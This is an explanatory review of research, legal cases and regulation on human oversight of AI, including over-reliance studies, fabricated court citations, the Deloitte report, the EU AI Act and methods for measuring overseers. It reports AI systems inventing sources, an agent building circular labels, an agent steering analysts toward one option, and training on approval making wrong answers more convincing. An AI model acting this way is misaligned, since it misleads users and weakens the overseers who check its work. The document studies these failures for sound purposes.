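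In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret. People who rate their chats may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that satisfaction falls only when people notice that something has gone wrong. Similarly, most participants whose advisers secretly promoted worse options still called those advisers helpful.

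Ratings like these could teach a model to behave worse if developers trained on them directly. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. Anthropic had trained this scoring model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test used 360 prompts written to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgement, and choosing the replies that the scoring model rated highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common.

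Conversation records also lack a comparison group. Someone who sent a hurtful message that Claude had written might have written a worse one alone, and someone who believed in a conspiracy might have found encouragement on a web forum. To measure how much the AI changed what these people did, researchers would have to vary its replies at random, as Anthropic did with its analysts. It would be unethical to confirm the delusions of people in distress, but researchers could test whether replies that question a doubtful belief lead to better decisions than current replies do.

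## Surveys, interviews and reported failures

Records from companies and courts show which AI outputs people accepted, but rarely show whether anyone checked them first. To find out, researchers have asked people about their habits and watched small groups at work.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% rely on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% of the general public are willing to trust AI systems. The work and public figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people rely on AI without trusting it.

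The 66% is a share of people rather than answers, so someone who sends a routine email without checking it could count the same as someone who never checks a contract. Leaving the email unchecked may be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm. The 56% includes only mistakes that people noticed. Those who check least will notice the fewest, so a low figure could mean either that people are careful or that they miss their mistakes.

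Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people who used it there at least once a week. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Participants also described a shift in their thinking towards verifying information and fitting the AI's responses into their work.

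The correlation between confidence in an AI and less checking does not necessarily show over-reliance. People may be confident in an AI on tasks where it has worked well for them, and sensibly check it less there. The survey could not test this because the researchers did not know which outputs were right.

Another weakness of self-reports is that people may not know what they did. A person who skims an answer and finds nothing wrong may sincerely remember checking it. The pilots in the simulator study described more caution than they had shown, and few of Anthropic's analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

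### Watching 20 professionals

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared what people reported with what they did. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company thought aloud while they worked with an AI agent. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had used to hire data scientists.

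The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a stand-in. The agent tended to do this circularly. For example, it might label everyone who attended few meetings as a leaver, then use meeting attendance to "predict" who would leave. Such a model looks more than 90% accurate but provides no information about real departures.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four of them counted as experts in data science. The researchers' AI grading aid sometimes missed it too.

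Ma and colleagues found that participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but understood the result less. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11. The study also reports that those who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who steered the agent's method scored 62% for validity, compared with 52% for those who left the method to the agent. A similar gap between participants with high and low understanding was not statistically significant.

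One designer, who had described their usual way of working with AI as human-led, sent only two prompts. In the first, the designer pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan. In the second, they asked the agent whether its work met the requirements. The resulting notebook was complete, but the designer could not explain any of the five points the researchers asked about.

Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. The experts were about as likely to understate their involvement as to overstate it. Some of the mismatch may come from the unfamiliar task, since participants were rating how they normally work. But 16 of the 20 gave the same answer when they rated themselves again after the session. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in what they had produced, but their work did not score higher.

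Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. Most noticed mistakes that they could spot by reading the text, such as a plan to leave out everyone who did not use the product under study. Almost nobody noticed mistakes that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis described correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, as meaningfully negative.

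The study is small, and its participants had half an hour, while applicants for the job had several days. With more time, some participants might have caught the circular label. But deadlines are common at work, and someone whose notebook looks finished has little reason to ask for an extension.

In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, 17 researchers interviewed from the natural, applied and social sciences described more careful habits. Several check an AI's answers against the original publications instead of accepting its summaries. They worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, and wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened.

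The institute recruited the interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so they may have thought about AI more than most scientists have. Nobody observed them at work, so the interviews are better evidence of what careful users want to check than of how often they check it. Users can already open a cited paper, but they can't tell from the answer alone which papers the agent ignored.

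### Six court decisions that did not exist

Opening the cited source would have prevented the best-known failure of this kind. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that a colleague became the lawyer of record, while Schwartz continued to research and draft.

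Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, and Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents against dismissal. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about invented material, records that the document he produced cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with their own quotations and citations. The firm explained that its research subscription gave it limited access to federal cases. Failing to find a case there might not have proved it was fake, but someone with fuller access could have quickly checked whether it existed.

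The colleague, Peter LoDuca, was the second check. Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* records that he signed the document under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023, without meaningfully verifying the cases. His signature was supposed to mean that he had taken responsibility for the contents, but he had not done the research.

Avianca's lawyers noticed on March 15 that they could not find several of the cases Mata's lawyers had cited. They had a strong reason to look, because each case counted against their client. In April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. Going back to ChatGPT was not an independent check, because the false citations had come from ChatGPT in the first place.

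The two lawyers began to admit the truth only on May 25, after Judge Kevin Castel had ordered them to explain why they should not be punished. In June, Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases After Relying on ChatGPT* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports Castel's view that sanctions might have been unnecessary if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases. An opponent caught the over-reliance after about two weeks, and most of the later trouble came from the lawyers' refusal to accept the correction.

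### More than 2,000 rulings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It had 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, it includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

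Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. A separate British collection has a similar pattern. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of the 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes such errors more often. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI to write court documents.

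In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), an American appeals court, cited Charlotin's database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's quarterly count has fallen since, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by November 23, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after three years of embarrassing headlines, or judges may have stopped mentioning something that no longer surprises them. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and it may still rise as Charlotin finds older rulings.

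Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to catch, so a drop in their number would not necessarily mean fewer errors overall. Anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, but Hicks points out that this shows only whether the case exists. Somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and lawyers usually need a paid service to find out whether a later court has overturned it. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to concede. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice such a concession.

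### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024 DEWR, the Australian government's employment department, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, without telling the department.

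Before publication, a department official checked the footnotes for faulty links and page numbers, but nobody seems to have checked whether the sources were real. DEWR's emails show that on July 1, 2025, the official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems. Nine were broken links, including those in footnotes 9 and 11, and three were missing or misplaced page numbers. Footnote 14 cited a law journal article that does not exist, but it had no link, so checking for broken links would not have exposed it.

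Deloitte's report appeared that month. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, with spotting the errors, which a journalist then sent to the department on August 22. Deloitte's report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the journalist's enquiry, the report used this article to support a design principle, although the article argued against some of the conditions that welfare systems impose.

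A second enquiry followed five days later. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal court order, but the order contained neither the sentences nor any paragraphs with those numbers. Rudge's expertise probably helped, since a specialist can notice when a book attributed to a colleague is unfamiliar. But searching a library for the books and opening the court order would have been enough to find the errors. Department staff later checked the footnotes one by one and marked many as impossible to find.

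Each side had reason to think the other had already done this. The department was paying for expert advice and expected Deloitte to assure its quality. Deloitte had internal rules on reviewing work and telling clients about AI use, but its staff did not follow them. The department learned from a letter Deloitte had sent to a different department that AI had probably contributed to the errors. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, which Deloitte repaid. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted responsibility for the failure of its review process.

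Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect any of its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since most of the review concerned the department's own rules and software. If so, the invented sources had not supported the conclusions. Either way, a reader who took the long list of footnotes as a sign of careful research would have been misled. The corrected version also needed correction, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further update replaced it in February 2026.

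### Why reported failures cannot give a rate

The lawyers and the consultants could have caught these errors with an ordinary search. Their failures are evidence that people leave available checks unused, but they provide little evidence about questions that nobody knows how to check. A rule requiring someone to open every cited source would have caught the errors in both documents, but it would not have helped Ma's participants, because the flaw in their case was in how the agent had defined its terms.

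Such cases also don't show how common the problem is. Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about. If that happens to one faulty document in five, his 2,334 cases would correspond to about 11,700 faulty documents. If it happens to one in 50, they would correspond to about 117,000. Calculating a rate would also require the number of court documents that people write with AI, which nobody records. In 2025 Charlotin suspected that there were many more cases than he had found, but he now thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

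Reported errors are also unrepresentative. Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes in court documents, and Deloitte's report was public, so an outside specialist could read it. Internal memos usually have neither kind of reader. Invented sources are also easier to prove than poor judgement, which can look like a difference of opinion.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to examine documents whether or not anyone has complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references, and finds that checks by journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of them. The audit could be this large because software can search for references automatically. Such a search would miss a real paper cited for a claim it does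 not contain, as happened to Carney's article, and counting those errors would require reading the papers.

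## What effective human oversight requires, in theory and in law

Deloitte's report and the court document in Mata's case both got past people whose job was to check them, so naming a responsible person is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Example of failure |
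|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | A stop button that doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it | A doctor who can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Someone whose mind wanders while watching a fleet of self-driving cars |
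| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks | A racist admissions officer who overrides high rankings of applicants of colour |

On this account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is morally responsible in this sense and also has the right intentions. So an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer to whom it gave no time, knowledge or authority.

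### How the conditions fare against the evidence

Causal power is the easiest condition to provide, but it achieves little by itself. The bail judges could override any recommendation, but about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. People can also have less power than they appear to. Anthropic's analysts were free to reject the agent's advice about the final recommendation, but by then their earlier choices had largely determined what it would be. People may also feel less informed when they can't affect the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had a meaningful choice.

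Epistemic access is the hardest condition to provide. The child-welfare workers had some access, because the case files still contained the facts that the faulty tool had lost. The people who judged answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had much less. They spent at least as long on the more misleading answers, but the time did not help them. A proof checker can verify the steps of a proof, but somebody still has to understand the statement being proved.

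Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with people who are bored, exhausted or drunk. The code reviewers at the software company knew their job and could reject any change, but each had about twice as many to review as before. Attention depends on the employer as well as the individual, so it makes sense to treat self-control partly as a feature of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) does this by applying research on job design to the four conditions.

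Effective oversight also depends on the overseer's intentions. Avianca's lawyers wanted to find fault with the cases cited against their client, and within about two weeks they noticed what Mata's own lawyers had missed. Just before a vote, bail judges seeking re-election were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can backfire, since an overseer who must file a report after every override may accept a doubtful output if they think they couldn't justify rejecting it.

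The main weakness of the account is that its definitions of causal power and epistemic access rely on the word "sufficient" without saying how much is enough. Whenever an overseer misses an error, one can conclude that their knowledge was insufficient, so the conditions can explain any failure afterwards without having predicted it. Sterz and colleagues keep the definitions vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of each. For yes/no questions, the rejection-ratio condition is one possible threshold.

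### Overseeing what people take an answer to mean

An overseer who meets all four conditions can stop a harmful action but may still miss a harmful interpretation of the AI's output. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI which of two wards to close to save money. The AI correctly answers that Ward B costs 12% more per patient. The manager tells the board that Ward B is inefficient, and the board votes to close it. Overseeing this decision would require five more things.

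1. A record of the question and how the manager framed it. The question assumed that a ward had to close, which nobody could tell from the answer alone. The record should also include choices the AI made along the way, such as how to measure cost.
2. Someone other than the user who states what the answer means. A colleague who read it before hearing the manager's version might point out that higher costs don't imply waste, because Ward B may treat sicker patients.
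3. Independent evidence, such as the hospital's own accounts and patient records. Asking the same chatbot again would not count, as Mata's lawyers discovered.
4. Alternatives the AI did not raise, such as sharing staff between the wards. The board could list its own options before anyone consults the AI.
5. Actions that can be undone. Closing the ward for a month before dismissing its staff would give people time to discover a mistake that everybody had missed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred questions that allow this.

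Each item addresses a kind of influence that can persist even when someone reads the answer carefully. The agent in Anthropic's experiment, for example, influenced analysts by making an honest case for only one option. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also argues that oversight requires meaningful alternatives. But nobody seems to have tested the five items together, and they would take hours of several people's time, so they make sense only for high-stakes decisions.

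They would not remove the AI's influence either. The board might go through all five steps and still close Ward B, because the AI had drawn its attention to a real problem. The board would then have reasons it could defend without citing the AI. Some actions also can't be undone. For example, a bank can't withdraw a forecast once its depositors have read it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include some of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must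 enable the overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

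The clause on automation bias only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, not to show that awareness reduces it. The evidence suggests that it may not, since general warnings did little in the experiments by Kıyak and colleagues and by Skitka. A court could still demand more, because the article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Sterz and colleagues expect that judges will have to work out what "effectively" means.

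They also point out that the list covers a system's output but not its input, although the fault in the child-welfare tool was in its inputs. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The text contains almost nothing about overseers' intentions, although the prospect of fines may encourage people to take the job seriously.

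None of these duties applies yet. Technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates.

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design later changes significantly |
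| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change |

A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment system indefinitely without coming under Article 14. The same amendments relaxed a duty to train staff, so providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

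Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers attended a course, but not that they catch its errors.

### When a score counts as a decision

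Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, under Article 22 as adopted in 2016, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid this rule by having an employee approve every decision.

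The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from the agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay, but left the decision about each loan to the lender. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the woman might have had no effective way to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender didn't know and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

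Under the ruling, the score's influence on the lender matters more than the lender's formal power to ignore it. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. Strong influence isn't evidence of over-reliance, since lenders should give more weight to an accurate score than to a poor one. Article 22 protects the applicant's ability to contest the result. It would not apply to the farming cooperative in Anthropic's experiment, because the analysts were recommending a policy rather than making a decision about a particular person.

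### Could oversight rules do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies require. The policies may then do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use.

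In Green's main legal example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, it raises the concerns about error and fairness that had troubled the court.

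Oversight rules can also shift blame to the people with the least control. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Matches that unreliable might still be useful leads, but the police leadership had decided to give them to detectives.

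Some of the guidance Green reviewed could make decisions worse. European and British data protection bodies have suggested that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. This gives organisations a reason to override good advice.

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. It would then have to test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. None of the 41 policies required agencies to test, before deployment, how people and algorithms work together.

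The Swedish mammography trial shows that such tests are possible, since it compared complete screening procedures, not just the AI. But when evidence is lacking, Green would usually let people decide without the algorithm, and without having to pass the same test. Where unaided people are much less accurate than the algorithm, waiting for proof also does harm.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion. Sterz and colleagues describe the results as mixed, cite the child-welfare workers as having caught errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before defining what would make it effective. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by researchers in psychology, law and computer science, adds that oversight can have purposes other than catching errors. For example, a patient may want a doctor who can explain a decision and reconsider it. The article calls the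 AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" for focusing almost entirely on reducing risk.

This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify telling patients that the person makes the AI safer. The In-Mind article cites strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. If the human adds nothing, this comfort is misplaced, which supports Green's concern about a false sense of security.

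### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

Overseers can have both authority and information and still fail to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

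Some professionals worked alone, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account or a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how it weighted each characteristic.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

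Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed whom the professionals chose, so frequent disagreement with an AI is poor evidence that overseers are filtering out its bias.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants had causal power and knew about the bias, but had little reason to act on it because they were paid for their applicants' performance, not for fairness. In later interviews and workshops, the 13 who took part tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. People instructed and paid a bonus to prevent discrimination might have behaved differently. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations set clear rules for overriding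 an AI, monitor the results and show decision-makers data on their own choices, instead of relying on individual judgement alone.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Most research on oversight concerns conventional AI, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, but people increasingly supervise agents that take many steps by themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves only the overall plan can't catch a mistake in a later step, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

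*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users tire of these requests and stop looking at what they approve. Like Bainbridge's operators, they also lose track of the task and get less practice at it.

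Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users quickly approve confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the agent may learn to produce more such summaries, which would weaken supervision further. Wen and colleagues found in an experiment that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, which supports the training half of this loop.

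Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate pages, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree that better logs and explanations would help, but explanations can increase misplaced trust, and no display can prevent the fatigue of a long session. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train it on the preferences of the same inattentive users.

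The evidence that people are overloaded is stronger than the evidence that they permanently lose their skills. The software company's reviewers had too much to read. The Norwegian endoscopists showed no lasting decline in skill after using AI, so Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the evidence supports.

One proposal is to combine several remedies, such as grouping related actions for review, automating checks that don't need judgement, scheduling breaks, practising without AI, and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. Combining them seems wise, since some have had disappointing results when tested alone. In an experiment on heart sounds, asking doctors for their own answer before they saw the AI's did not make them more accurate.

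Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as reviewers approving the same share of actions in less and less time. This might mean that the reviewers are tired or that the agent has improved. To find out which, an employer could plant errors and see whether the reviewers still catch them.

### Measuring an overseer with planted errors

Suppose a bank plants 20 errors among the outputs an overseer reviews, and the overseer catches 14, or 70%. With so few errors, luck could have made a large difference. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for the overseer's true catch rate:

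[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.7, *n* is the 20 planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 48% to 85%, so the overseer might miss anywhere from one in seven such errors to about half. If the bank planted 200 errors and the overseer caught 140, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

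The catch rate alone isn't enough, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. Suppose the overseer also reviewed 180 outputs that the bank knew to be right, and rejected nine of them, or 5%. The rejection ratio is then 70/5 = 14. For yes/no decisions, an overseer with that ratio would improve on an AI that is 90% accurate, which requires a ratio above 9, but not on one that is 95% accurate, which requires a ratio above 19. However, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 7 to 28, so a test of this size couldn't show whether the overseer would improve on either AI.

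Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. An error inserted into a finished document often contradicts the text around it, while an AI that makes a real mistake may build the rest of its answer on it, as happened with the circular models in Ma and colleagues' study. Earlier checks may also have removed the obvious real errors. Overseers who know that their employer plants errors may look harder, or learn to search for the planted kind. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of planted errors. If half of the AI's real errors resembled the planted ones and the overseer caught only 20% of the others, the true catch rate would be 45%.

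The bank could reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors that somebody discovered later. It could also have two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 30 real errors, the other finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 15 of the second's 25 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of about 50 errors. Together they found 40, so about ten would remain. The real number is higher if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, which is likely.

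Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when an overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance. The bank would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it.

Judgement calls need a different test, because there may be no error to plant. An employer could randomise the AI's recommendations, as Anthropic did, and measure how often overseers follow them. It could also test whether overseers look for alternatives by removing a sensible option from the AI's answer and seeing whether they ask about it.
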